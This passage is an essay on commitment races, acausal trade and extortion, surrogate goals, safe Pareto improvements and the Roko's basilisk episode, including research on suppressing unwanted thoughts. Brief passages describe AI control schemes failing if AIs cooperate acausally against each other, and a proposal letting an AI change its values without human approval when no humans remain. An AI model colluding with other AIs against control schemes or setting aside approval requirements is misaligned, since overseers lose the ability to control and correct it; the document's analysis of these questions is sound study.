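The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligence would have plenty of time to commit. It has to do so before it learns other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberations become too long for others to simulate, but neither deadline is urgent. The superintelligence can take its time deciding what to demand, commit to that, and only then simulate the others. Waiting to simulate them should be easy, because they are products of processes as complicated as evolution,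 which nobody simulates by accident.

The agent's own commitment thus ends the delay, much as in Kokotajlo's proposal. The post also suggests what to commit to. Two sides divide a pie, and each demands 51% without seeing the other's demand. Each has also committed to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the share each side ends up with, then

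*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so *x* = 47. Each loses 3 points compared with an even split, which is unpleasant but no catastrophe.

The losses grow quickly, though. If each side demands 50 + *e* percent and leaves the other 50 − *e*, the same rule gives each 50 − 3*e*. If both demand 60%, they get 20% each, and if both demand about 67%, they get nothing. The scheme requires both sides to guess each other's demands closely, which, according to the post, superintelligences should be able to do. But they have to do this without modeling each other well enough to be influenced.

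The post's author soon worried about this tension too, adding on April 13 that the scheme assumes both parties can choose a commitment without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be threatened. The author gave the scheme a 75% chance of working, then reported a "potentially fatal flaw" on April 16.

The flaw concerns agents that have become like a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. Alice could add an exception to her policy and yield to any agent that committed itself in this way before realizing she would make the exception. This seems to do her no harm, because her exception can't have encouraged those agents to commit. But if everyone reasons like this, agents benefit from turning into rocks as long as they do so without knowing about the benefit, and the race may start again.

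A commenter offered a different reason to refuse rocks, which is that refusing responds to someone's earlier decision to become the rock or build it. If unfair bargainers often do this, others will learn to suspect all rocks. This reason works only if Alice's refusal has some influence on a simpler mind that can't simulate her. The post's author first thought that was impossible, then allowed that a complex mind may be made of simpler algorithms that a simpler mind could imagine. What remains of the original argument is a way to keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating.

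### Leaving it to wiser AIs

If superintelligences might be able to handle the problem, people could build AIs that share their goals and leave it to those AIs. A forum post from June 2025, about the kinds of wisdom aligned AIs would need before making irreversible decisions, supports part of this plan. Its author suggests that learning more about the details of acausal trade might be inadvisable. Agents may avoid basing their decisions on certain evidence about their trading partners, because using it could change the deal they get. Their choices then rest on prior beliefs that evidence can't settle.

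The same post argues against handing over everything. It describes two copies of an extremely capable aligned AI wondering what to do about acausal trade. One estimates a 0.213 chance that distant superintelligences make decisions as it does. The other asks why the first trusts the principles behind that number. They decide to have copies of themselves reflect on this, then realize that they are those copies. Looking up their developers' views doesn't help, because they would have to decide how to idealize those views.

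The difficulty is that some questions determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake but have no clearly checkable answer. Examples are which decision theory to follow and how to form beliefs about possibilities one has never considered (awareness growth). An AI can excel at everything people can test and still start out with attitudes to these questions that its makers would reject on reflection. Its successors would inherit those attitudes, so the flawed starting point could lead to flawed results.

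Even an instruction to defer to one's wiser self can lock in one's current way of reasoning. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its early self would have wanted, and defines wisdom partly by its current rules for assigning prior probabilities. If it later stops thinking in terms of priors, the commitment still binds it to those rules. In another of the post's examples, Alice worries about conflict and commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She would have preferred Yudkowsky's graded refusals if she had known about them. Kokotajlo's version of postponement would have let her learn more about bargaining methods before committing.

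Wei Dai also worried that AIs that learn how to handle threats from people, or defer to them, would handle threats badly. Humans often give in to bluffs, governments negotiate with terrorists, and people may handle acausal threats even worse because they are so unfamiliar. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that deferred to humans would be about as competent as those humans, but noted that human societies mostly function anyway. Most people would probably pay a kidnapper's ransom, yet kidnapping remains uncommon because governments suppress it. It is unclear what could similarly suppress extortion between agents that never make contact.

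DiGiovanni thinks people can safely defer some of these questions, but fewer than optimists suppose. Skill at ordinary problems doesn't guarantee skill at commitment races, and people might build bad commitments into early AIs before any wiser system can flag them. At a minimum, DiGiovanni suggests telling aligned AIs to be cautious about thorny problems in decision theory when they may have to act without consulting humans. The humans would then need to understand the problems well enough to give useful advice.

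### What an agent might settle before it looks

The commenter who doubted the rule against exploitation proposed leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs while making sure in advance that failed bargaining does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on this approach in April 2026. Its subject is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Formally, let *P* be a set of ways the agents might bargain, and let *f* be a change that turns each *p* in *P* into *f*(*p*). Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

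*uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*p*)

for every agent *i* and every *p* in *P*, where *uᵢ* is agent *i*'s payoff. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, which is where Kokotajlo's two AIs came to grief.

In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could keep its demand but add a clause saying that if the talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices, provided the other side has such a clause too. Both are then better off, and neither has conceded anything. Agents could also agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

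Surrogate goals apply the idea to threats. Alice gives her successor a new aversion to something harmless, such as a certain pattern drawn in sand. If an extorter threatens to draw the pattern, the successor gives in exactly as often as Alice would give in to a threat of real harm. The extorter can make this threat instead of a harmful one, and if the successor refuses, the extorter draws the pattern, which does no real harm.

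With the earlier figures, a victim who gives in 30% of the time loses 730 on average, because she pays 100 when she gives in and suffers 1,000 when she refuses. If the extorter threatened the surrogate instead, she would lose only 30 on average by her original values. If drawing the pattern costs the extorter 4 instead of 5, its average gain rises from 26.5 to 27.2, so it has a reason to threaten the surrogate.

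The punishment that is easier to carry out can expose victims who rarely give in to new threats. It lowers the compliance rate at which committing to a threat becomes worthwhile from about 4.8% to 3.8%, so a victim who gives in 4% of the time would now attract a threat. Keeping the two punishments almost equally hard to carry out makes this effect negligible. An extorter may still carry out the original threat if it committed itself before considering surrogate goals or if it wants to cause real harm.

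Alice can design a surrogate goal without knowing who might threaten her, so it suits an agent that hasn't yet thought about potential blackmailers. It also matters whether she adopts the goal before or after setting her demands. If she adopts it first, her successor still fears punishment when it chooses its demands. If she sets her demands first, knowing that later punishments will be harmless, she has little reason to moderate them. The other side may foresee this and refuse to take part.

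The Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet settled what the other side would insist on. The other side might want Alice to make the same demands whether or not it takes part. It might also want her demands to match what she would have demanded had she known beforehand that it wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement, meets the first condition but fails the second.

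According to the agenda, a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the game of Chicken, this would limit Alice's loss to 1 instead of 10. But the result assumes that agents can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Alice can decide on such a clause before she looks at Bob, but it can protect them only if each can inspect the other's program. Surrogate goals might require less inspection, since the other side may only need to confirm that the goal has changed. The center plans to study this.

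The center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. A hasty commitment or a well-meant safety rule could rule them out. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills all the humans, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to ask.

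An agent that postpones every commitment until it finishes its studies may also wait too long to set up these arrangements, if they are harder to set up once another agent has moved first. Kokotajlo's proposal avoids this problem if the agent postpones only its study of adversaries and can still adopt a surrogate goal early.

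## What the restraint costs in trade and knowledge

An agent can adopt a surrogate goal or a rule of graded refusal without studying any particular agent. But if it never studies other agents, it misses trades with those that would have offered it something, and it leaves some questions about the world unanswered.

### Trade and extortion need the same model

To trade with Bob acausally, Alice has to work out what he would do if she helped him and what he would do if she didn't. He can extort her acausally only if she works out the same two things, though he would then be threatening a penalty rather than offering a favor.

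The bluffing problem carries over as well. Suppose Bob gains 100 if Alice helps him and loses 5 by returning the favor. She helps a sincere partner with probability *a* and a cheat with probability *b*. Sincerity earns Bob 95*a* on average and cheating earns him 100*b*, so he has a reason to be sincere only if

100(*a* − *b*) > 5*a*.

If Alice's picture of the trader is so vague that *a* equals *b*, he does better by cheating. Her vagueness therefore removes his motive to deliver, just as it removes an extorter's motive to punish.

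Here too, Alice can't tell how much detail is safe without studying Bob first. With *a* at 0.3, Bob benefits from being sincere once the gap between *a* and *b* exceeds 1.5 percentage points, whereas the threat in the earlier example needed 3.5, so there might be a level of detail at which Alice can trade but nobody can extort her. But valuable favors tend to take more to return, and if returning this one took 20 instead of 5, the gap would have to exceed 6 points, which is more than the threat needed.

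Some proposals are both a trade and a threat. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex, a new superintelligence called 9-tsiak concludes that an older one probably exists and would destroy it. It considers negotiating a conditional surrender, backed by weapons that could ruin whole regions of space for its rival. The surrender benefits both compared with a war, but it is extortion compared with an easy victory for the older AI. The two expect to meet, so the case isn't purely acausal, but agents that never meet would have the same trouble agreeing on which alternative to compare the proposal with.

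### Cooperation without a model of anyone

Another kind of cooperation relies on agents being similar instead of predicting each other. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that if people take the values of distant agents into account, similar agents elsewhere are more likely to do the same for them. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

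The argument starts from a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter played with friends. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and reply with C or D. Sending C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, each gets $38, and if everyone sends D, each gets $5. A participant who sees her own reply as evidence about the others has a reason to send C, and she needs to know only that they reason as she does. In a large enough universe, many agents who will never meet might be in this position.

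Oesterheld distinguishes cooperation based on similarity from acausal trade. Trade requires the agents to have models of each other, whereas similarity directly creates the correlation between their decisions. Oesterheld therefore recommends that people cooperate this way, while others usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction co-written by Chi Nguyen, gives a toy calculation in which 10,000 of a million agents share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or spread $3 evenly over the values of all million. Your choice to spread the money makes each like-minded agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to do so, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Spreading the money then brings your values about $30, compared with about $21 for taking the dollar.

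Nearly all of the $30 comes from agents with other values, so the result depends on how strongly your choice correlates with theirs. If the 0.1 points fell below about 0.07, taking the dollar would be better. Nguyen thinks the real correlation is strong enough, but the introduction describes this as highly contested. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory will also reject most of the argument.

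If acausal trade works, most of it should survive a rule against modeling extorters. The agents need only broad guesses about each other, such as that those who cooperate in this way prefer more resources to fewer. The agents they help don't even have to be able to help them back. Alice may benefit Bob, who can do nothing for her, because her choice correlates with that of someone who can. She can reason this way without learning whether a particular extorter would carry out a punishment.

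Knowing more about the others can even destroy the cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells each participant that nearly all the others will send D. The participant's own reply is then no longer useful evidence about theirs, so she sends D too. Since everyone hears much the same news and responds the same way, the prediction comes true. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A participant who had committed to C before going to the post office could have heard the prediction and still sent C.

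People show a similar pattern. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld cites, participants cooperated most when they didn't know what the other player had chosen. They defected 63% of the time in that case, compared with 97% when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that they have strong intuitions about acausal reasoning in daily life.

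Threats could still enter when the agents settle on a compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models this as a bargaining problem, which requires a "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no compromise. The agents could assume that each would then pursue its own values, or that each would choose its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that a compromise based on the second assumption can leave an agent worse off than no cooperation.

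Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter here, because nobody makes an explicit threat, but leaves the choice of disagreement point open. An agent that wants to avoid extortion has a good reason to assume that coercion doesn't matter, because it then doesn't have to work out how much harm each of the other agents could do.

### How much is left to lose

The restraint mainly rules out detailed deals with particular partners, which may be worth little anyway. Alice can only guess whether a distant Bob exists and what he wants. Even if she guesses correctly, his idea of a fair bargain may not fit hers, or his makers may have designed him to refuse such deals.

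This uncertainty reduces the value of trade twice over. Suppose that giving Bob *x* units of help costs Alice *x*²/2, so that each unit costs more than the last, and that Bob is in the same position. If both are certain that the other exists, each gives 1 unit at a cost of ½ and comes out ½ ahead. If each puts the probability of the other's existence at *q*, giving more than *q* units isn't worthwhile. Each then pays *q*²/2 and receives *q* units with probability *q*, for an average gain of

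*q* · *q* − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

At *q* = 10%, the gain is a hundredth of what it is under certainty. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with observing this "double decrease", and finds roughly the same pattern when benefit grows with the square root of resources. When benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, the gains shrink more slowly.

A huge number of possible partners could make up for the small value of each deal. But Alice could hardly model them one at a time, so she would have to rely on what they have in common. Doing that is closer to the broad cooperation that the restraint still allows.

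The double decrease also means that one agent's restraint reduces other agents' gains. If half of all potential traders declined to model anyone, *q* would be halved for the rest and their gains would fall to a quarter. This matters to Alice too if agents like her tend to make the same choice.

*Acausal trade barriers*, a post about controlling AIs, points out that several control schemes depend on AIs working against each other and can fail if the AIs trade acausally. Developers who rely on such a scheme would welcome the loss of this trade, because an AI that can't make these deals is safer for them.

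### Looking at some agents and not others

Alice could try to study only the agents that seem likely to be traders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking at everyone gives her a 0.02 chance of finding a trade worth 1,000 and a 0.005 chance of exposing herself to extortion and losing 5,000. A filter could screen out 90% of extorters, but it would also screen out 30% of traders.

| Whom Alice looks at | Expected gain from trade | Expected loss from extortion | Net |
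|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those who pass the filter | 14 | 2.5 | +11.5 |

Alice can also gain from a less accurate filter. If a filter lets through a share *t* of traders and a share *e* of extorters, she nets 20*t* − 25*e*, which is positive whenever *t* is more than 1.25 times *e*. For example, a filter that let through half of the traders and 30% of the extorters would net her 2.5.

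But the example treats the chance of extortion as fixed, when it depends on what Alice does. An extorter that can predict her can also predict her filter, and may try to resemble a trader. Alice would lose everything she gained from trade if 56% of extorters got past the filter instead of 10%. The same would happen if the filter still let through only 10%, but her openness to trade made extortion more attractive and raised the chance of meeting an extorter from 0.5% to 2.8%.

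The same dependence can also help Alice. If she were known to refuse all threats, most extorters would have no reason to make any. Suppose only one in 20 would still punish her for refusing, and would have spared her had she not looked. By looking at everyone, she would then lose 1.25 on average and have a net gain of 18.75, which is more than she would gain with the filter.

The example also assumes that the filter can sort agents safely. But the filter can only tell an extorter from a trader by examining how the agent's behavior depends on Alice's, which is the information she was trying to avoid.

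Alice could use a filter that judges agents only by superficial features, such as the kind of process that produced them. That would be safe but inaccurate, since the same process might produce both traders and extorters. Or the filter could read everything and pass along only the offers of trade. Threats then couldn't affect what Alice does, so extorters would gain nothing by threatening her. But Alice and the filter together would be an agent that reads threats and ignores them, which is a refusal policy. It would work only as long as no threat pressured the filter into passing it on.

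### Deals that depend on not knowing

Some deals are possible only while neither side knows a certain fact. Two homeowners can insure each other against lightning until it strikes one of the houses. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines such deals made before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically.

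Its main example is two great powers racing for an overwhelming lead. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power values resources logarithmically, so it values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If the odds are even, each values the race only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, though they could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

If one power wins the race with probability *p*, the two powers together would accept any total above 10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1−*p*)) units instead of racing. The rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus from a deal.

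| One power's chance of winning | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

The leading power would no longer accept an even split once its chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Forethought also shows that, whatever the current odds, the two sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they learn more. News that moves the odds closer to even would increase the surplus, but an equal shift the other way would reduce it by more.

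So not knowing who will win preserves the deal, much as not computing the digit of π preserves an agreement with Omega. But to agree on a split, each power has to consider its rival's chances, how much the rival would accept, and what would keep the rival from cheating. At even odds, a power that refused to think about its rival would be left with a gamble worth 100 units when it could have had 5,000.

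The restraint is mostly of the second kind, so the paper is more evidence against it than for it. The case for postponement is stronger, unless it lasts too long. If the powers waited until the odds were 90 to 10, more than a third of the original surplus would be gone. Waiting could also make them more vulnerable to pressure, since Forethought expects threats and outside options to matter more once everyone knows how strong each power is.

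These powers can talk to each other and inspect each other's weapons, which acausal traders can't do. The lesson about uncertainty applies most directly to agents that update on what they learn. An updateless agent could discover that it had won and still keep to the bargain that looked best beforehand, so learning the result would harm it less.

Forethought also warns that people who make early deals may sign away enormous resources before they are wise enough to judge what they are giving up. The paper suggests capping the share that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting a future AI model cancel deals that were badly conceived from the start. It leans toward introducing the most promising kinds of deal gradually. These concerns resemble the reasons for not letting an agent commit itself in haste, but they support limiting deals rather than refusing to consider any.

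### What distant powers might want

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a case for thinking about powerful strangers. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for any entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that contains us, or a god. He thinks some such host probably exists, because there are so many ways it could.

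The host may care about places it can't reach, and may have agreed on norms for how others should behave there. Bostrom argues that people would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms. He compares the moral reasons to those that apply in a train's sleeping compartment when all the other passengers want the window open. You may owe them some deference even if you are strong enough to shut it. He concludes that any superintelligence humans build should be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest toward the host.

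An agent that refused to think about distant powers would have trouble being a good citizen among them. But one way the host could influence places it can't reach is the method an extorter would use. It controls other places that the inhabitants care about, and it can make what happens there depend on its model of how they behave. Bostrom's description covers both rewards and punishments, so learning what the host wants could mean learning what it would do to those who disobey.

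The risk of learning about a norm depends on how much one learns. The norm's general content, such as being cooperative, is as safe to think about as the norms Critch expects civilizations to share. Learning in detail how the norm is enforced would be riskier.

Bostrom's argument also allows for delay. A superintelligence would be better than people at discovering the norms, so people could try to preserve their options until they can consult one. But he warns that the norms may already apply to what people do. Some prudent reasons for obeying them might also depend on uncertainty that would disappear as people learned more. If so, waiting could weaken the motive to cooperate, as it does for Forethought's great powers.

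The case that this restraint loses anything rests on a long chain of assumptions. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, argues that his claims about how aliens and advanced AIs think, and what motivates them, need better support. According to a longer version of the reply, the case also requires that a superintelligence could discover the host's preferences. If it couldn't, declining to think about the host loses nothing. For now, people can do little more than guess that cooperation and restraint are safe choices, and many would favor them anyway.

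### Questions an agent would have to leave alone

An AI that practices this restraint also gives up knowledge unrelated to making deals. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* notes that an AI that doesn't think about aliens at all would have to avoid the Fermi paradox, a question it would otherwise naturally ask. The paradox is that people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe.

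Some approaches to the Fermi paradox don't involve alien minds. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a set of answers about a research paper, explains that existing estimates are uncertain enough to leave a large probability of little or no alien life. That conclusion comes from combining distributions for the uncertain quantities, without considering what any alien would want. Other approaches require thinking about such minds. For example, Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* reports a proposal by the researcher Sergey Ivliev that aliens may have handed over space exploration to superintelligent AI, and evaluating that proposal requires considering how such an AI would behave.

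Even Ivliev's question is probably harmless by the test used earlier, since a general view of how AIs explore space doesn't show whether one of them would punish a refusal. A ban on the whole subject therefore rules out more than it has to, but its boundary is easier to recognize. An AI with limited tasks may lose little, since according to Arbital no known task of that kind requires thinking about distant superintelligences. Scientists, or an AI that was supposed to help them, would lose more.

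Research on extortion itself would suffer more. Yudkowsky's graded refusals, surrogate goals and open-minded updatelessness all came from people who thought about how threats work. If everyone had avoided the subject, an agent that learned about an extorter would have no better defense than its instincts.

Much of this research can continue under the restraint because it uses invented extorters. Bob's program and the payoffs in Chicken don't describe any real agent, so studying them gives no real agent a reason to threaten anyone. A researcher can also prove that a policy is safe against a whole class of extorters without finding out whether any exist.

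Invented cases can't show how common the stubborn extorters are. In the game of Chicken, daring is Alice's best policy only if fewer than 10% of predictors are crazy. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Without knowing which, she does best by swerving, for a payoff of −1. If she could find out, she would dare in the first case, for −0.1, and swerve in the second, for −1, which would nearly halve her expected loss, to 0.55.

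This figure describes a population, so Alice could learn it without learning what any one predictor will do. Learning it is still risky if she hasn't settled how she will respond. Oesterheld similarly warns that researching whether a compromise benefits you can do harm if you haven't properly committed yourself first. Alice should therefore decide what she would do at each possible figure before she starts counting.

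## Whether people can keep from thinking about it

The advice not to think about blackmailers assumes that people can keep a frightening thought out of their minds. It also assumes that people could model an extorter well enough that not thinking about one protects them from something worse than fright. The evidence on these two assumptions is very different.

### What kind of hazard the idea is

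In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. If Roko's argument is wrong, as most of its first readers thought, learning it doesn't expose anyone to extortion. The argument can still be an information hazard, because it is true that it exists and frightens people. Bostrom allows for harm that depends on a mistaken belief. In one of his examples, a man who obeys everything in a certain scripture comes to harm when he learns, correctly, that it tells him to drink sea water.

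Several of Bostrom's categories fit some part of the problem.

| Kind of hazard | How the harm arises | Example from acausal extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details get out | Alice reads Bob's code |
| Idea | A general idea is enough, without details | Someone hears that extorters might exist |
| Attention | Something already public becomes more prominent | A ban makes people curious |
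| Evocation | A vivid presentation stirs up harmful mental states | A story about torture frightens more than a table of payoffs |
| Commitment | Learning something makes it harder to commit credibly | A victim who understands a threat finds it harder to refuse |
| Knowing too much | Having the information makes someone a target | An extorter punishes only people who understood the threat |
| Psychological reaction | The information causes distress | A reader has nightmares |

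Bostrom's example of a commitment hazard is blackmail, which can't begin until the target learns that the blackmailer has something to reveal. This hazard and the hazard of knowing too much both require an extorter that responds to what its victim knows, but nightmares can occur without any extorter.

Bostrom thinks it is often best to carry on as if there were no hazard, and that more information may help when partial information causes the harm. In other cases a person can avoid the source. When Bostrom's father missed a televised soccer match, he would stay away from the news until the replay. This took little effort, but it also required others to keep quiet, and Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the match live, would drop hints about the result.

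### The ban on LessWrong

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said he was removing the post because it might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. The worry about nightmares had some basis, since Roko had written that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was already having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky banned the topic for several years.

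According to LessWrong's account, the ban had the opposite of its intended effect. A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage on the forbidden idea to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor took Yudkowsky's comments to mean that LessWrong's users believed the idea. The passage grew into its own article, which remained the main source on the episode for several years because the people who knew most about it couldn't discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

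Slate also reported that at least some LessWrong members accepted the premises. According to LessWrong's account, none of the outlets making such claims had cited evidence other than the moderation itself. The user Gwern thought only a few members took the basilisk very seriously.

Bostrom's paper, published while the topic was still taboo, warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. No one can know how far Roko's post would have spread if Yudkowsky had ignored it, and LessWrong's account cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

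It is easier to show that the ban also did harm by keeping rebuttals off the site. People who met the idea elsewhere got the frightening part without the objections. LessWrong published its own account in 2015, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, in the hope that readers would no longer have to rely so much on speculation.

Yudkowsky's general rule was that experts on an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails. That rule makes sense for a weapon design that lacks only one part, but it works badly when an idea's main known harm is fear, because frightened readers can't check the assurance that the idea fails.

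### Reassurance that doesn't last

By the time Raemon wrote *worrying less about acausal extortion* in 2023, the site's moderators were hearing from about one new user a month who was worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the newcomer would ask about some special case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon came to think that no explanation would satisfy such people because they were caught in an anxiety loop, which they prolonged each time they tried to understand the problem well enough to stop worrying.

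For example, the commenter mentioned earlier, who had worried for about ten months, had spent several days confronting the fear by reading about it, and felt stuck. Critch's *Acausal normalcy*, which Raemon recommends as a calmer way to think about the subject, had made things "a bit more scary". The commenter was reacting to Critch's claim that arguments can replace simulations, which makes dangerous thinking sound easier.

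Raemon also offers an argument for stopping. If acausal trade is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This omits a possibility Raemon lists elsewhere in the essay, that the danger is real and a person can do something about it. Someone who hasn't decided how to respond to threats could gain by thinking just long enough to settle on refusing them. But that takes a few minutes and requires no facts about any particular extorter. The argument is therefore weak against ever considering the subject, but much stronger against dwelling on it for months.

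Some readers objected to the tone. One wrote that making "moving on" the goal avoids taking the question seriously, and that worried people would resent such advice without an argument about extortion itself. Changing how someone feels, the reader added, is not an argument. Raemon largely agreed and rewrote the opening to explain more and persuade less. Raemon also admitted that the case for worrying about acausal extortion may look to a newcomer much like the case for worrying that AI will kill everyone, which Raemon does take seriously. The newcomer may have no obvious way to tell which fear deserves more thought.

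The objecting reader suggested a better reason for moving on, which is that many questions would matter enormously if anyone could make progress on them, but a person who can't has no practical reason to keep trying. Accepting this doesn't require proof that extortion is impossible, and an anxious person will never find such a proof complete.

The essay recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and a therapist, who doesn't have to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon would bet that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases where the worry lasts over a month. These are guesses, and Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But Raemon knew about 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and were calm about it. They aren't a random sample, but they show that people can know the idea well without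 suffering from it.

### The 2026 post and its critics

The April 2026 post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans had a similar reception. One critic replied that preoccupation with the basilisk was a bad use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist, since other dangers were more concrete and urgent. Another thought the post dealt with arguments instead of reality, and asked whether anyone was actually being blackmailed. This critic suggested asking the theoretical question about a non-human agent, because nobody can model humans well enough to answer it about them.

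Horosphere, who wrote the post, replied that there had never been a chance to avoid the idea while knowing that it was dangerous. On first hearing of the basilisk, Horosphere had dismissed it, somewhat uneasily, on causal grounds. It began to make sense only after Horosphere learned about functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory. This is a serious difficulty for any defense based on ignorance, because a person has to know roughly what an idea is to choose not to learn it, and here even the rough version is frightening.

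Horosphere also practiced some of this restraint, declining to work through the argument for specific possible worlds partly to avoid becoming "more deeply entangled". Yet Horosphere said that even if they could contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the basilisk would be a reason not to.

The victim with a vague picture in the earlier example is in this position, and gives in to an extorter that was only bluffing. Deciding firmly not to comply would help such a person more than avoiding further detail.

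### What happens when people try not to think of something

Many people believe that trying to suppress a thought makes it return more strongly. This belief owes much to experiments that the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews those experiments and later work.

In the standard experiment, two groups spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. One group first has to suppress the thought, and then both groups may think about anything they like. The group that suppressed it usually reports thinking of the bear less often while trying to, but more often afterward. Psychologists call the later increase the rebound effect.

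In Wegner's explanation, one mental process takes effort and searches for other things to think about, while another takes little effort and checks whether the unwanted thought is coming back. When the person tires, gets distracted or stops trying, the search ends, but the checking has kept the thought easy to bring to mind. A rival explanation, which seems especially relevant to the basilisk, is that people may notice the thought keeps returning and infer that they must want to think about it. A frightened person could similarly take each return as a sign that the thought is important.

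The rebound effect is well known but not firmly established. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found a small to medium effect, but it ran in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases in one and 46% in another. The most recent also found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and after correcting for this, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. The finding that people have the thought less often while actively suppressing it held up after the same correction. However, they may have it more often if they have to do something else demanding at the same time.

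A second type of experiment is more encouraging. Participants learn several dozen pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and either recall the second or keep it out of mind for a few seconds. In a surprise test afterward, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they hadn't seen since the learning stage. Two meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect in healthy people. One of them found no significant effect among the people who most need this ability, those with psychological disorders or milder symptoms.

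Unlike the other design, the white bear instructions name the forbidden thought, so participants have to remember what they aren't supposed to think about. "Don't think about blackmailers" has the same defect. Niczyporuk doubts that it is fatal, because participants do think less about the bear while they are trying not to.

### Training people to suppress their fears

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, directly tested whether suppressing real fears is good for people, which the evidence above doesn't show. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults in 16 countries and had them list future events they feared, along with neutral and hopeful ones, each with a cue word as a reminder. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practiced suppressing their fears. The other 59 practiced suppressing thoughts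 of neutral events, so that both groups got the same training and attention from an experimenter.

On each trial, participants looked at the cue for four seconds, recognized the event and then stopped themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each event, which adds up to less than two and a half minutes per fear.

The fears did not rebound. Only one of the 120 participants remembered more details of the suppressed events after training than before. Of the 61 who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid afterward, but five found the fears they hadn't suppressed more vivid as well. Fifteen became more anxious about suppressed fears, and the same number became more anxious about the others.

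Mental health improved more in the group that suppressed fears, though the difference on a combined index only just reached statistical significance. The most anxious participants gained the most. Among 23 who began with high anxiety, worry scores fell by 44% on average. Three months later, the group that had suppressed fears was still less depressed than before the training. The two groups no longer differed on the combined index, but participants who started out more anxious kept more of their gains.

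An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the trial could give therapists a more balanced view of suppression but wanted more research and case-by-case judgment. That seems right, since the anxious subgroup was small and nobody told the participants that thinking about a fear could make it come true. A person who fears acausal extortion may believe this, so each failure to suppress the thought would give them a new reason to be afraid.

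The training also differs from the usual advice to avoid reminders. Participants faced each reminder of their fears dozens of times and practiced not letting their thoughts go any further. Someone who stays off every website that mentions the basilisk gets none of this practice.

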